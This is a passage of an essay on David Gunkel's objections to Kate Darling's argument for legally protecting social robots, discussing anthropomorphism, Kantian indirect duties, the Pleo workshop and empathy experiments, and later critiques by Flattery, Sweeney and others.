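# David Gunkel's response to Kate Darling's case for protecting social robots

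## Darling's argument for protecting social robots

Robot ethicists disagree about "robot rights", the question of whether morality or law should ever restrain what people do to a machine. Much of the debate is about future robots that think or suffer as humans do. Kate Darling, a researcher in robot ethics and law who did much of her work at the MIT Media Lab, focuses on robots already on sale. She argues that legislators may come to protect some of them because people feel for them, and because cruelty to them may make people crueller. The philosopher David Gunkel, author of *Robot Rights*, approves of part of this argument but objects to its grounds.

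Social robots are physical robots designed to interact with people through social cues such as voice, gesture and expression. Anthropomorphism is the human tendency to see feelings, intentions or other human traits in things that may lack them. An indirect duty concerns how a person treats one thing but is owed to someone else. For example, a guest's duty not to scratch the host's table is owed to the host, not to the table. A being has moral standing if it counts morally for its own sake, so that someone can wrong it. Darling's argument does not require robots to have moral standing.

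Darling first presented the argument in *Extending Legal Rights to Social Robots* (2012), at the We Robot conference at the University of Miami School of Law in April 2012. That September, the magazine IEEE Spectrum published a shorter essay, *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (2012). A revised version of the paper appeared under the essay's main title as a chapter in the collection *Robot Law* in 2016. Darling also changed "limited legal rights" in the abstract to "limited legal protections". The second wording suits the argument better, since a right normally belongs to a holder who can be wronged.

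### From toasters to animal law

Manufacturers design toasters to make toast and social robots to engage people socially. Darling thinks this social design affects people regardless of what they know about how the robots work. One of her examples is Pleo, a toy modelled on a baby dinosaur, which cranes its neck, wags its tail and whimpers when it senses the edge of a table. Buyers don't have to believe that Pleo feels anything to grow attached to it. Darling writes that people grow attached to such robots because of "a difference in how we perceive them", not because the robots are inherently different from toasters.

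Darling collects cases in which people responded to robots as if they were alive, despite knowing they were not. Owners of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, reported taking it out of the room before they undressed and feeling guilty when they put it back in its box. Students at the Media Lab would put up a curtain between themselves and Kismet, a robot face that simulates emotion, because its expressions distracted them. Another case involves a robot that was not designed to be social. The United States military was testing a machine shaped like a six-legged stick insect, which cleared landmines by stepping on them. Each explosion took off a leg, and the robot crawled on with the rest until the colonel in command called off the exercise as inhumane.

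One objection to Darling's argument is that children have always loved dolls. *Kate Darling on Robot Ethics* (Zuckerman, 2013) reports that when Darling spoke at Harvard's Berkman Center in 2013, an audience member asked whether anyone would worry about people torturing stuffed animals. Darling answered by citing the psychologist Sherry Turkle, who found that children distinguish between dolls and robots. A child chooses to project feelings onto a doll and can stop, but has less choice about responding the same way to a robot that demands attention.

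Darling then argues that people want to protect the things they relate to. She draws her evidence from animal law, which she thinks has followed popular sentiment more closely than biology. Americans have pushed through bans on slaughtering horses for meat, though no biological difference between horses and cows would justify treating them so differently. Campaigners for whales won little support until the public heard recordings of whale song. She suggests that people may dislike seeing someone hold a kitten by the tail less because it hurts the kitten than because they are uncomfortable watching a reaction that looks like suffering.

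Animal protection laws also apply to owners. A farmer may not mistreat his own chickens, because other people care enough to restrict what he does with his property. Darling concludes that if a society protects animals out of attachment and "regardless of their capacities", it may someday want to protect social robots on the same basis.

The animal cases do not fully support that conclusion. Horses, cows, whales and kittens can all suffer, so the examples show that sentiment leads people to protect some creatures that can suffer and not others. None of them involves lawmakers protecting something that everyone agrees feels nothing. Darling acknowledges that many people will not want to extend protection to things that do not suffer, and that one might reject sentiment as a basis for law even in the case of animals. She then gives a second argument, which does not depend on how many people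 care.

### Kant's dog and the kicked robot

Immanuel Kant held that people have no direct duties to animals, only an indirect duty to be kind to them. *Why Indirect Harms do not Support Social Robot Rights* (Sweeney, 2022) quotes at length his example of a man who shoots his dog because it can no longer work. According to Kant, the man does not fail in any duty to the dog, since the dog "cannot judge", but he damages the humanity in himself that he ought to show to other people. Kant says that a man who is cruel to animals "becomes hard also in his dealings with men".

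Darling argues that if we treat animals inhumanely "we become inhumane persons", and that this reasoning "logically extends" to robotic companions. Her example is a toddler kicking a robot pet. The parents step in partly because the toy was expensive, but also because the child could easily equate kicking the robot with kicking a cat or another child. Darling suggests that a general rule against abusing such robots would do for society what the parents do at home, and that it might spare a child the sight of older children "torturing" a toy like one the child loves. She extends the worry to informed adults, who she thinks may subconsciously blur the line between alive and lifelike.

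Either of these arguments could hold without the other. If nobody minded seeing a robot kicked, the first would fail, but the second would still hold if kicking robots made people more violent. A public that loved its robots might demand protection for them even if abusing them didn't change how anyone behaved.

The second line of argument therefore depends on a causal claim, at least as a case for legislation. At the 2013 talk, Tim Davies of the Berkman Center described Darling's argument as virtue ethics, which concerns people's character, and observed that law generally acts on the consequences of behaviour instead. One can think badly of a man who enjoys tormenting a toy, but to justify fining him, one would want to know that the behaviour makes him or somebody else more dangerous.

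Darling points to laws in many American states that treat animal abuse as a possible sign of child abuse and have officials look into both. Sweeney objects that this shows only a correlation, since a violent temperament could explain both kinds of cruelty without either causing the other. She adds that robots are a harder case than dogs, because people believe that pain causes a dog's yelp but not a robot's. Darling has come to agree on the first point. In *Could You Kill a Robot Dinosaur?* (2021), an excerpt from her book *The New Breed*, she writes that animal abuse "could just be an indicator" of violence towards people, and that research on whether children who abuse animals become more violent is mixed.

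### A workshop and an experiment

Darling's best-known evidence comes from a workshop she ran with Hannes Gassert at the Lift conference in Geneva in early 2013. According to her book, about 30 people aged roughly 25 to 40 split into five groups, each with a Pleo. They named the robots, played with them and dressed them up for a fashion show. After about 45 minutes, the hosts had them leash the Pleos to the table legs and sent everyone out for coffee. When the groups came back, the hosts told them that the robots had tried to escape and needed corporal punishment.

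People protested. Some tapped their robots softly on the back, one woman swept hers into her arms, and another participant took out the batteries, explaining a little sheepishly that this would spare it the pain. The hosts then uncovered a knife, a hammer and a hatchet. Darling had expected some participants to say that it was only a robot, but nobody did. One woman was told she could save her group's Pleo by smashing another group's. She raised the hammer, but stopped mid-swing and petted the dinosaur instead. After the hosts threatened to destroy all five robots, a man finally volunteered his group's and struck its neck with the hatchet.

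Darling herself says the workshop "wasn't science". It had no comparison group, the hosts egged people on in front of a crowd, and the toys were expensive. Accounts agree that participants destroyed one robot, and only under threat, but they differ on other details. In a comment printed soon afterwards in Improbable Research's *Abusing robots* (2013), Darling mentioned four groups and an hour and a half of interaction, while Zuckerman's notes mention six robots and an audience of legal scholars. In her book she calls the participants "unsuspecting", but the workshop description in IEET's *Harming and Protecting Robots* (2014) said the workshop would explore "hurting and killing robots", so anyone who had read it may have arrived ready to play a part.

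The participants' comments afterwards matter at least as much for Darling's argument. They had just refused to hit the Pleos and felt uncomfortable mistreating them, but when Darling and Gassert asked whether the law should protect robots from abuse, most called the idea ridiculous. Darling compares this reaction to the resistance that early animal campaigners met from people who thought cruelty was wrong but laws against it were excessive. The historical comparison is fair, but it cannot show that opinion on robots will change in the same way.

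Two years later, Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015) reported a controlled study in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*. They recruited 101 people through university mailing lists and asked each to strike a Hexbug Nano, a small toy that scuttles like an insect, with a mallet. They randomly assigned each person to one of six conditions. The Hexbug either moved or lay still, and it came with no story, a story about its past experiences in the lab, or a personal profile saying that its name was Frank, that he was friendly and easily distracted, and that his favourite colour was red. The researchers measured the seconds between the instruction and the blow, and counted a refusal as one second more than the longest delay recorded.

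People waited 3.53 seconds on average when the robot had no story, 5.44 seconds when it was introduced as Frank and 6.06 seconds when they had read about its experiences. Most of that difference came from the robots that lay still, for which a story raised the average delay from 2.58 to 6.45 seconds. For moving robots the difference was small enough to be due to chance. On a standard empathy questionnaire, participants who scored above the middle on "empathic concern", a tendency to feel compassion for others, hesitated for 6.39 seconds, against 3.55 for the rest. This is some evidence against the idea that people merely dislike breaking valuable things, since compassionate people have no obvious reason to value a Hexbug more.

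Movement by itself made no significant difference (4.84 seconds with it, 5.13 without), which does not fit well with the landmine story or with Darling's general view that autonomous motion prompts anthropomorphism. She and her colleagues suggest that some participants may have disliked insects, or that the Hexbug's crude scuttling may have disappointed people who had just read about a lively character. The larger gap for the legal argument is that the experiment tests whether empathy affects how people treat a robot, whereas the Kantian argument depends on the reverse claim, that treating robots badly reduces empathy. In YES! Magazine's *Can We Learn About Empathy From Torturing Robots?* (2015), Darling said she hoped to find out whether robots could change people's habits of empathy, and in the 2021 excerpt she still lists that as the bigger, unanswered question.

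### What the law would forbid

Darling proposes modest protection for robots, similar to the laws against animal abuse. As she reminded the host of Hidden Brain's *Could You Kill A Robot*, those laws forbid unnecessary cruelty but not killing, so switching a robot off would not be an offence. Robots would not gain labour rights either. When someone at the Berkman talk asked whether they should unionise, she replied that rights should follow needs and that there is no evidence robots mind long hours. Her answer is sensible, but it relies on the nature of robots themselves, which her argument about abuse sets aside as a test.

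A law protecting social robots would have to define them. Darling's working definition is an embodied object, with a certain degree of autonomous behaviour, "specifically designed to socially interact with humans". She notes that this may be too broad, and that it also leaves out robots that people grow fond of though they weren't designed for it, including military robots such as the colonel's stick insect. Lawmakers would also have to decide what counts as mistreatment and, she adds in the conference paper, what counts as a robot's "death".

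Protecting robots also has drawbacks. It limits what owners may do with their property, enforcement takes money, and new rules could discourage useful research. *Silicon Rights* (2012), a blog post that reproduces long passages of the conference paper, preserves two more concerns. Some critics think that social robots already encourage people to stop caring about the difference between real and fake. Companies might also exploit people's emotional bonds with robots, and legal protection could make that worse by raising the robots' market value and speeding their spread.

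Darling calls her paper's analysis "descriptive" and offers it as a basis for normative debate. She predicts that people will grow more attached to robots and that some will ask for laws to protect them. Whether lawmakers should agree depends, she writes, on what law is for. If it is a social contract that records what most people want, they should turn the demand into law. If it is a tool for steering behaviour towards the greater good, they must weigh the benefits and drawbacks first. On either view, she adds, lawmakers have a practical reason to accommodate the demand, because ignoring strong feelings causes discontent and sometimes disobedience.

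Darling's recommendation is conditional throughout, and she urges outright only that people start discussing the matter. A critic who thinks feelings are a poor guide to morality could accept her whole forecast and still reject the law. On *Hidden Brain* she called the idea of a legal status for robots "a little bit of a provocation" and tied it to evidence that violence against lifelike objects desensitises people. Later in the conversation, though, she said that if people found the abuse of advanced robots offensive, she saw no reason why laws should not protect the robots on that ground alone, as they do cats and horses.

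### *The New Breed* and after

In *The New Breed* (2021), Darling extends the comparison with animals well beyond cruelty. People have long worked with animals whose abilities differ from their own, and Darling wants people to treat robots as similar partners rather than as substitutes for human workers. She also uses ancient laws on wandering oxen as a model for deciding who pays when a robot does harm.

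Darling has become more cautious about the original question. In *How We Treat Animals Will Inform Our Future With Robots*, she told Selinger (2021) that campaigners in the 1800s who could not win legal protection for animals for the animals' own sake began to argue that cruelty to animals leads to cruelty to people. She said they did not have "a shred of evidence" and that the claim caught on because of prejudice about the lower classes. In 2012 Darling had borrowed this idea from Kant as a reason for protecting robots, but here she presents it as part of the history of how protection laws get passed.

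Darling now says she wants evidence to guide the rules and is "not satisfied with intuition". She also suspects this wish is partly futile, because research may never settle the question and the law may follow people's emotions regardless. Selinger asked whether the arbitrary triggers that make some robots cute and others annoying would then determine which robots the law protects. Darling said yes, and added, "I'm not saying it's the best path."

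Still, in the book Darling agrees with the philosopher Martha Nussbaum that emotions help people judge what matters, and she advises readers to accept their anthropomorphism, stay aware of it and let reason direct it. She responds to the fear that kindness to robots uses up sympathy that humans need by citing a 2019 study by Yon Soo Park and Benjamin Valentino. It found that Americans who favoured government health assistance were over 80 per cent more likely to support animal rights than those who opposed it. Like the link between animal abuse and child abuse, this is a correlation, and it concerns animals, so it can only suggest that sympathy for robots would behave the same way.

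Darling, who now leads a research team on robotics, ethics and society at the Robotics and AI Institute, has a different emphasis in her more recent public remarks. In a spring 2026 lecture at Duke University, reported by the Sanford School of Public Policy, she again started from anthropomorphism but stressed the danger to people who anthropomorphize. Some companion apps had used emotional cues to sell paid upgrades, and users suffered real distress when features disappeared. "The only way to address it is with regulation," she said, referring to the companies. Her older idea came up when she met students that day. According to Reasin, an undergraduate who attended, Darling praised the Amazon Alexa setting that prompts children to say please, because she thinks how people treat non-humans largely reflects their ethics.

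## What Gunkel accepts, and his objections to feelings and appearances as a basis

Gunkel responded to Darling in the article *The Other Question* and in the fifth chapter of *Robot Rights*, both published in 2018. In each, he sorts the debate using the philosopher David Hume's distinction between "is" and "ought." Hume noticed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality describe how things are and then, without explanation, start saying how things ought to be. Facts alone do not entail a duty. To conclude from a dog's pain that kicking it is wrong, one also needs a premise about what people ought to do, such as that they ought not to cause needless pain.

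Gunkel separates two questions. He treats "Can robots have rights?" as a question of fact about whether robots have, or could have, the capacities that usually qualify a being for rights, and "Should robots have rights?" as a question about what people ought to do. If the facts don't determine what people ought to do, either answer to the first question can be combined with either answer to the second, which makes four positions possible.

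### Four positions

The most familiar position is that robots cannot have rights and so should not have them, because a robot is a tool. Müller (2021), in *Is it time for robot rights?*, presents Gunkel's scheme as a table and lists the philosopher John Searle under this position, though he also quotes a remark that even Searle never ruled out machines with the relevant capacities. Nick Bostrom represents the opposite position, that robots can have rights and should have them once they qualify. This is the properties view, which holds that moral standing depends on a being's own properties, such as whether it can suffer.

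Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, represents the position that robots can have rights but should not. In her 2015 blog post *clones should not be slaves*, she agrees that nobody should own a being with moral standing. Since people will own whatever they manufacture, she concludes that they should not manufacture such beings. John Danaher, a philosopher who discussed Gunkel's article on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, thinks the more interesting "should" question is whether people should build robots that qualified for rights, if they could.

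Gunkel puts Darling in the remaining position, that robots cannot have rights but should have them. He bases the "cannot" on her concession that today's robots lack the capacities that usually qualify something for rights, and the "should" on her argument that people experience social robots as more than objects and that this may justify protecting them.

Müller remarks that this combination looks "contradictory". He doesn't explain why, but the natural reason is that it makes no sense to demand the impossible. If robots cannot have rights, nobody can be at fault for not granting them.

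The contradiction depends on what "cannot" means. In Gunkel's scheme it means that robots lack the usual qualifying capacities, and a legislature can protect something that lacks them. Corporations are already persons in law. Müller says that legal personhood has no bearing on which beings have moral standing. Later in the article he argues that a teddy bear, a football club's flag or a religious symbol can deserve consideration because it matters to someone with moral standing, and he calls the object's own standing "derived". So Müller also thinks that people can have reason not to damage a thing that cannot itself be wronged, which is very close to Darling's view of robots.

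Gunkel's remark would hold against someone who said that robots cannot be wronged and yet have a moral right not to be abused. Darling does not say this, and her change from "rights" to "protections" makes this clearer. Gunkel's chapter title, "Even If Robots Cannot Have Rights, Robots Should Have Rights", also reads more like a concession than a contradiction. His label still doesn't match her position exactly, because "cannot" suggests a permanent bar, whereas Darling is talking about today's robots, and "should" is firmer than her conditional recommendation.

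### What Gunkel credits

Gunkel thinks Darling's argument fits how people respond to robots, while Bryson's advice works against those responses. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), Bryson argued that robots should be "servants you own", though she has since dropped the word "slaves". She wrote that people have limited time and attention for social relationships, and that they may take what they give a machine away from each other. She also argued that treating robots as responsible agents lets companies and armies shift blame onto their equipment.

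Bryson therefore argues that builders have a duty to make robots to which owners have no obligations. A robot should have a mass-produced body and continuously back up its memory elsewhere, so that nobody in a burning building would hesitate to save a person instead of the robot. Where possible, it should not look human, and owners should be able to inspect its program.

Gunkel objects that this asks people to suppress responses they can't easily suppress. Danaher, who finds the objection persuasive, calls Bryson's programme a form of "asceticism". Avoiding human shapes would not be enough to prevent these responses, since soldiers have grown attached to bomb-disposal robots that nobody designed to be lovable. Bryson herself gives another example from the mid-1990s, when she worked on a humanoid robot that did not function at all. Well-educated colleagues kept telling her, unprompted, that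 unplugging it would be unethical.

However, Bryson does not want to stop people from naming or petting their robots. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* (2016), she compares robots with fictional characters, who can move adults who know they don't exist. She and Gunkel disagree about whether good information can keep such feelings from turning into a sense of obligation. Darling's Pleo workshop gives some support to both. Participants were reluctant to hit the dinosaurs, which fits Gunkel's view, but most of them scorned legal protection, which fits Bryson's.

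Gunkel also cites two laboratory studies of empathy. In *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot* (2012), Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues showed people one video of someone treating a Pleo kindly and another of someone torturing it. Some viewers had spent ten minutes with the robot beforehand, and the rest had never seen it. Scientific American's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots* reports that there were forty volunteers and that the robot cried and choked in the torture video and purred and babbled in the other. The torture video produced more physiological arousal and more negative feelings, and viewers said they felt concern for the robot. Those who had already met a Pleo reacted no differently, so the reaction did not depend on prior attachment. It is unclear from the study's design how much of the reaction came from the distressing sounds alone.

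Suzuki, Galli and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring empathy for human and robot hand pain using electroencephalography*, recorded electrical activity in the brains of 15 students as they looked at photographs of human and robot hands. Some photographs showed an accident, such as a knife cutting a finger, and matching ones showed the blade a short distance away. The painful scenes produced a stronger response than the harmless ones for both kinds of hand between 500 and 650 milliseconds after a photograph appeared, but only for human hands between 350 and 500 milliseconds. The difference between human and robot hands in the earlier period fell just short of statistical significance, and the researchers urge caution about it. They suggest people may find it harder to take a robot's perspective. They note that their robot hand had the same basic shape as a human one, so the result may not carry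 over to a machine without fingers.

Both studies support the modest claim Gunkel needs, that people react to the abuse of a robot as more than damage to equipment. A later experiment, Bartneck and Keijsers's *The morality of abusing a robot* (2020), suggests that this extends from feelings to moral judgments. People rated 16 videos of violence and abuse, and the experiment found no significant difference in how moral they judged the same treatment of a robot and of a human. None of these studies shows that the reactions are a good guide to what people owe robots.

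Gunkel also takes from Darling the point that rights for robots need not be human rights. In *2020: The Year of Robot Rights*, an essay for the MIT Press Reader, he credits her with it and complains that journalists and academics keep confusing the two. He relies on the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, who broke rights down into claims, powers, privileges and immunities. A being can have one of these without the others. Gunkel's example is a French proposal to give household robots such as Alexa a right to privacy to protect the family's data, which would not require giving Alexa the right to vote. Darling's proposal is similarly narrow. Gunkel repeated the point in Sentience Institute's *David Gunkel on robot rights* (2022), where he said that robots' rights might overlap with human rights but would probably form a very different set.

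### Whose feelings count

Gunkel nonetheless rejects Darling's position. In his LSE review of *Robot Rights*, Ignas Kalpokas reports that Gunkel quickly dismisses the position because it is sentimental, focuses on appearances and uses robots to serve people's emotional wellbeing.

Gunkel quotes Kant against moral sentimentalism, the view that moral judgments rest on feelings. Kant held that feelings differ endlessly in degree, so they cannot provide a uniform measure of good and evil, and that nobody can use their own feelings to judge for other people. Darling writes that "we" perceive social robots differently from toasters. Gunkel asks who belongs to this "we", and whether the feelings of someone who sees only a toy count for less.

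Feelings about robots do vary, as Darling's Hexbug experiment found when it measured how long people hesitated. In *Empathy-related individual differences in brain responses to robot and human pain*, Chin, Haring and colleagues (2026) showed 39 adults photographs of human and robot faces, some with a needle piercing the face. Participants rated human and robot pain differently, but their brain responses to the two did not differ significantly. The brain responses to both varied with one aspect of participants' self-reported empathy. Bryson adds that feelings about robots are easy to exploit. She writes that people extend moral concern even to plush toys, and she expects companies that sell robots to take advantage of this.

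How much this objection weakens Darling's case depends on how she uses feelings. They are too inconsistent to serve as a standard of right and wrong, but legislation does not need unanimity. The American bans on slaughtering horses, for example, also bind people who would eat horse meat. If the law's job is to record what most people want, then "we" are the majority, and a vote can settle Gunkel's question. But a vote doesn't justify letting the majority's feelings limit what other people do with their own property. Defenders of animal protection can justify such limits by pointing to the animal's pain, while defenders of Pleo can appeal only to people's feelings.

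Darling's other argument, that cruelty to robots makes people crueller, is less open to the objection about feelings because it is about effects. But differences in feeling could still matter. On Kant's account, cruelty to a dog hardens a man because he stifles the sympathy he would otherwise feel. Someone who feels nothing for a robot has no sympathy to stifle, so cruelty to robots may harden only people who already feel sympathy for them, if it hardens anyone.

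Danaher says he had not read Darling and relied on Gunkel's account of her. He accepts that these objections may have some force, but thinks the same problems "plague our approach to humans as well". He is right that the problem is general, since people's sympathy for other humans is also uneven. But most defenders of human rights do not base those rights on sympathy. They hold that a prisoner whom everybody hates still has rights because of what he is. Darling cannot say the same of an unpopular robot, since she has set aside what robots are in themselves.

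Hume offers sentimentalists a better answer. He raised the problem of "is" and "ought" while arguing that morality comes from feeling rather than reason, and he knew that feelings vary. He thought people correct for this by judging from a general point of view that discounts their own interests and their closeness to those involved, much as they allow for distance when judging an object's size. Darling's advice to let reason direct one's anthropomorphism is similar. But concern for robots may not survive this correction, because sympathy in Hume's sense is a response to someone's pleasure or pain, and a careful observer knows that Pleo feels neither.

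### From how robots appear to how people should treat them

Gunkel's objection to appearances returns to the gap between facts and duties. He thinks the properties view tries to cross the gap by reasoning from what a robot is to how people ought to treat it. Darling seems to avoid this, because she doesn't rest her case on the robot's nature. Gunkel replies that she has only replaced one fact with another. She reasons from how the robot appears to people, and that it appears lifelike to them is still a fact. (He makes this objection on terms he goes on to question, since his own view, drawn from Levinas, reverses Hume's order and puts the obligation to respond before the facts.)

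Danaher doubts that Darling's view is so different from the properties view, because people largely have to judge a being's properties by how they experience it. For example, nobody observes another person's pain directly. He later developed this thought into "ethical behaviourism", the theory that if a robot behaves roughly like a being that everyone agrees has moral standing, people should grant the robot the same standing. Müller criticises this theory.

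As a reply to Gunkel, this overlooks that Danaher defends appearances as evidence of something else, while Darling wants Pleo's whimper to matter even if Pleo feels nothing. A friend's wince is evidence that she is in pain, and one might later learn that she was acting. Darling does not offer the whimper as evidence of pain. Müller also points out that a manufacturer can design a robot specifically to make people believe it has moral standing.

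A better defence of Darling is that she mostly doesn't derive duties from appearances. She predicts that people will demand laws to protect robots, which may be wrong but isn't a claim about what anyone ought to do. Her argument about what lawmakers should do adds a premise about the purpose of law. If the law ought to give most people what they want, and most people want robots protected, then lawmakers ought to protect them. Her argument about cruelty works the same way. If abusing robots makes people crueller, and the law ought to discourage whatever makes people crueller, then lawmakers have a reason to discourage the abuse. In both cases the "ought" in the conclusion comes from an "ought" in the premises. Gunkel can dispute those premises, but then he is arguing about what law is for and can no longer use Hume's objection to deriving an "ought" from an "is".

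The objection has more force where Darling relies on the history of animal law. People have protected animals out of attachment, but that doesn't show that they were right to, let alone that they should do the same for robots. Bryson makes the general point that few people consider precedent enough to establish what is right. The objection also applies to Darling's remark on *Hidden Brain* that public offence could be reason enough to protect robots. Her argument would also need the premise that a majority may forbid an owner to do something harmless because it upsets them. Many liberals reject that premise, and laws against cruelty to cats don't depend on it, because cats suffer.

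## The objection that robots would be protected only for people's sake

Gunkel's central objection is to Darling's argument from Kant. In *Robot Rights*, he replies that on this view the main reason to give robots legal rights "is for our sake", which makes the proposal "thoroughly anthropocentric", meaning that humans are the reason for the protection. He also objects that it "instrumentalizes others", because it treats animals and robots as instruments of human self-interest and makes their rights "all about us". A law against kicking robot dogs, for example, would exist for people's benefit and protect the robots only as a side effect.

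Gunkel also says that Darling adopts Kant's argument without hesitation. That is roughly true of her 2012 paper, where she moves from animals to robots in a sentence, though even there she says only that protecting robots may encourage people to behave better. It was less true of Darling by the time Gunkel's book came out. The philosopher Tobias Flattery, in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights* (2023), points to a 2017 interview in which she acknowledged that no study had shown a causal link between mistreating robots and mistreating people. She made sharper remarks about the missing evidence later still. But these doubts are about whether cruelty to robots leads to cruelty to people, and Gunkel would object to the argument even if it did, because the robot would still matter only as a means.

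### A wrong conclusion or a wrong reason

Even if Gunkel is right about this, Darling's conclusion could still be correct. A father might stop hitting his son only because it was making him short-tempered with his colleagues. His reason is bad, but he should still stop. Similarly, a society might protect robots for a poor reason when a better one was available. The objection would then be grounds for changing the justification but not the law.

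The reason for protecting robots still matters, because it determines how far the protection goes. Sweeney suggests that smashing robots might give people a safe way to let out aggression. If researchers confirmed this, the Kantian argument would give nobody a reason to spare a robot. Suppose men who beat their dogs likewise became gentler with their families. The Kantian argument would give them no reason to stop, but the beatings would still be wrong because they hurt the dogs.

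The objection is stronger for animals than for robots. Kant granted that dogs feel pain but thought their pain mattered only for its effect on people. That leaves out what most people now think is the main reason not to beat a dog, which is that it hurts the dog. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that Kant misread his own theory and that it supports direct duties to animals. It is hard to say what the argument leaves out in the case of the robot dinosaur Pleo, unless Pleo has interests of its own.

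Flattery makes this reply, arguing that people who use the Kantian argument for robots accept the properties view, treat sentience (the capacity to feel pleasure and pain) as the property that matters, and assume that robots lack it. On those assumptions, a robot is not an "other" that people could wrong by using it, just as a carpenter does not wrong a hammer by using it. Gunkel therefore needs the further premise that robots might matter for their own sake.

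Flattery adds that nobody can fairly reject the argument for depending on its prior commitments. That goes a little too far, because a critic can reject an argument by giving reasons to reject what it assumes, and Gunkel gives some. He says that philosophers can't agree which properties confer moral standing, and that nobody can be certain which beings have them. These are reasons for doubt about robots, but they don't show that a robot has anything at stake. Until someone shows that, the objection that protecting robots for people's sake "instrumentalizes others" assumes the point in dispute.

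### The argument in two premises

If the objection leaves Darling's conclusion standing, the argument for it has to stand by itself. Flattery defends it in this form:

1. If people regularly treat sentient-like robots badly, they become more likely to treat humans badly.
2. People ought to avoid doing things that would make them more likely to treat humans badly.
3. So people ought to avoid treating sentient-like robots badly.

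A sentient-like robot is one that looks and behaves as if it could feel. Treating it "badly" means doing what would be wrong if it had moral standing. *Flattery* assumes the second premise, as an obligation that other considerations can outweigh, and focuses on the first, an empirical claim about most people.

The first premise is about regular mistreatment, but the conclusion covers any mistreatment. The premise doesn't apply to the man who struck one Pleo with a hatchet, once and under pressure. A defender could say that the way to prevent a habit is to forbid each act. The argument for a law needs that extra step, since courts mostly punish single acts.

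Deborah Johnson and Verdicchio (2018), in *Why robots should not be treated like animals*, reject the argument's comparison of robots to animals. They accept that people grow attached to robots as they do to animals. But robots, unlike animals, do not suffer, and Johnson and Verdicchio think the comparison misleads people, even about how the treatment of humanoid robots affects the treatment of humans. Flattery answers that Kant gave moral standing only to rationally autonomous beings, so an animal's suffering was never his moral reason for treating it well. Kant worried that people who see an animal in pain could get used to ignoring it. A robot that yelps convincingly might have the same effect.

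Sweeney's point that people believe in a dog's pain but not in a robot's is a better objection because it concerns what a person gets used to ignoring. Sweeney thinks of a social robot as a machine plus a fictional character that people imagine around it. Fiction can stir strong feelings without changing anyone's conduct. People leave a cinema in tears and laugh about it minutes later, and few would make a life decision out of sympathy for a film character.

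Flattery replies that people's moral reactions depend more on what they see than on what they believe. He cites two experiments from 2007 in which Christoph Bartneck and colleagues found that people were more reluctant to strike or switch off robots that simulated intelligence and emotion. He also mentions a 2015 video in which a Boston Dynamics employee kicked the company's robot dog, Spot, which scrambled to keep its balance. The video angered the public, though nobody thought that Spot could suffer. If robots set off the same reactions as animals do, Flattery argues, people who keep overriding those reactions may weaken them, and they need those reactions when dealing with other people.

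Bartneck's group, however, seems to have taken the reluctance as a sign that participants attributed some life or intelligence to the robots. If that is right, the reactions followed people's beliefs, which would support Sweeney's view. Flattery says the experiments don't warrant this reading, and he is right that people can hesitate to hit something without believing it is alive.

Even on his reading, the experiments support only the first step of his explanation, that robots set off moral reactions. He also assumes that overriding a reaction weakens it, and that a reaction weakened by robots is weaker towards humans too. Surgeons learn to override a strong aversion to cutting into people. Kant told his students that English juries excluded surgeons and butchers because they were inured to death, but few people today would expect a surgeon to be more violent at home. People can apparently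 suppress a reaction in one setting and keep it in others. Sweeney's cinema example doesn't settle the matter either, because it involves only watching, not doing something like kicking a robot.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow, writing about sex robots, suggests that abusing a robot can encourage the abuse of people only if it represents the abuse of people. Flattery thinks this condition doesn't rule out the effect. If people unconsciously see a human in the humanoid robot they are smashing, the condition is met. If they don't, he says, the condition must be false, since people react morally to robots anyway. The second half of this reply is weak, because Sparrow's condition is about what changes behaviour, and a person can wince at a robot's treatment without behaving any differently afterwards.

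### Video games, cruelty to animals and children's habits

In *Robot Rights*, Gunkel compares the worry that cruelty to robots leads to cruelty to people with the long dispute over violent video games. Researchers have not settled whether such games make players violent, and he notes that ethical limits prevent the experiment that would settle it. No review board would let researchers give people months of violent play and then the means and opportunity to assault somebody. His comparison is therefore a reason not to be confident either that cruelty to robots has this effect or that it is harmless.

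Sweeney draws a bolder conclusion from the same comparison. She cites research in which adolescents who played computer games, including the most violent ones, tended to be closer to their families, in better mental health and less inclined to use drugs or alcohol. She infers that a ban might have done harm. But these findings are correlations, and happier teenagers may have more time to play and more friends to play with. Sweeney rightly refuses to treat the correlation between animal abuse and child abuse as proof of a cause, and the same caution applies to the research on games.

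Flattery cites a 2020 resolution of the American Psychological Association linking violent games to more aggression and less empathy, and acknowledges a 2019 study that found no such link. He thinks robots are more worrying than games because they are physically present. Sweeney partly agrees, because kicking a robot is very like kicking a person, whereas pressing buttons on a controller doesn't teach anyone to fire a gun. But she gives the example of a student who learns self-defence against a robot. When he first faces a human, he encounters warm skin, sweat and the knowledge that he can cause pain. She thinks this last barrier remains as high as before. That may be true, but she offers no study of people who have practised on robots.

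Flattery thinks the better comparison is with cruelty to animals, which studies have repeatedly linked to violence against people. He grants Sweeney's point that an underlying trait could explain both, but replies that abusing animals may still strengthen that trait. This is plausible, but people who torment animals know that they are causing pain, so even firm evidence about them would not undermine Sweeney's distinction between dogs and robots.

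There is little evidence about artificial agents themselves. Flattery wrote in 2023 that he knew of no study showing that treating robots badly causes people to treat humans badly. Sweeney mentions a 2021 study by Hiniker and colleagues, in which children did not appear to carry ways of talking they had practised with artificial agents into their conversations with people. She takes this as a hint that children keep the two apart. The finding is relevant to the worry of David Levy, another advocate of robot rights, that children who see their parents scream at a robot or hit it may come to think they can treat people the same way. Sweeney answers that children also see their parents hit a laptop when it crashes. But the study was about conversation, so it is weak evidence about violence.

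The first premise is therefore a reasonable guess. That may be enough for a parent, who can stop a child from kicking a robot without stronger evidence. Sweeney makes a similar distinction when she says that teaching her child to destroy teddy bears in sacrificial ceremonies would be legal, but not good parenting. A legislature has to justify restricting what adults do with their own property, and here the second premise is also a problem. Drinking more than a little alcohol makes people likelier to treat others badly, and perhaps stressful jobs such as policing do too. Flattery accepts that nobody could ban everything of this kind and leaves open how much of morality the law should enforce. Sweeney adds that legal protection might hold back useful robots such as PARO, a robotic seal that keeps people with dementia company.

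### A reason not to build such robots

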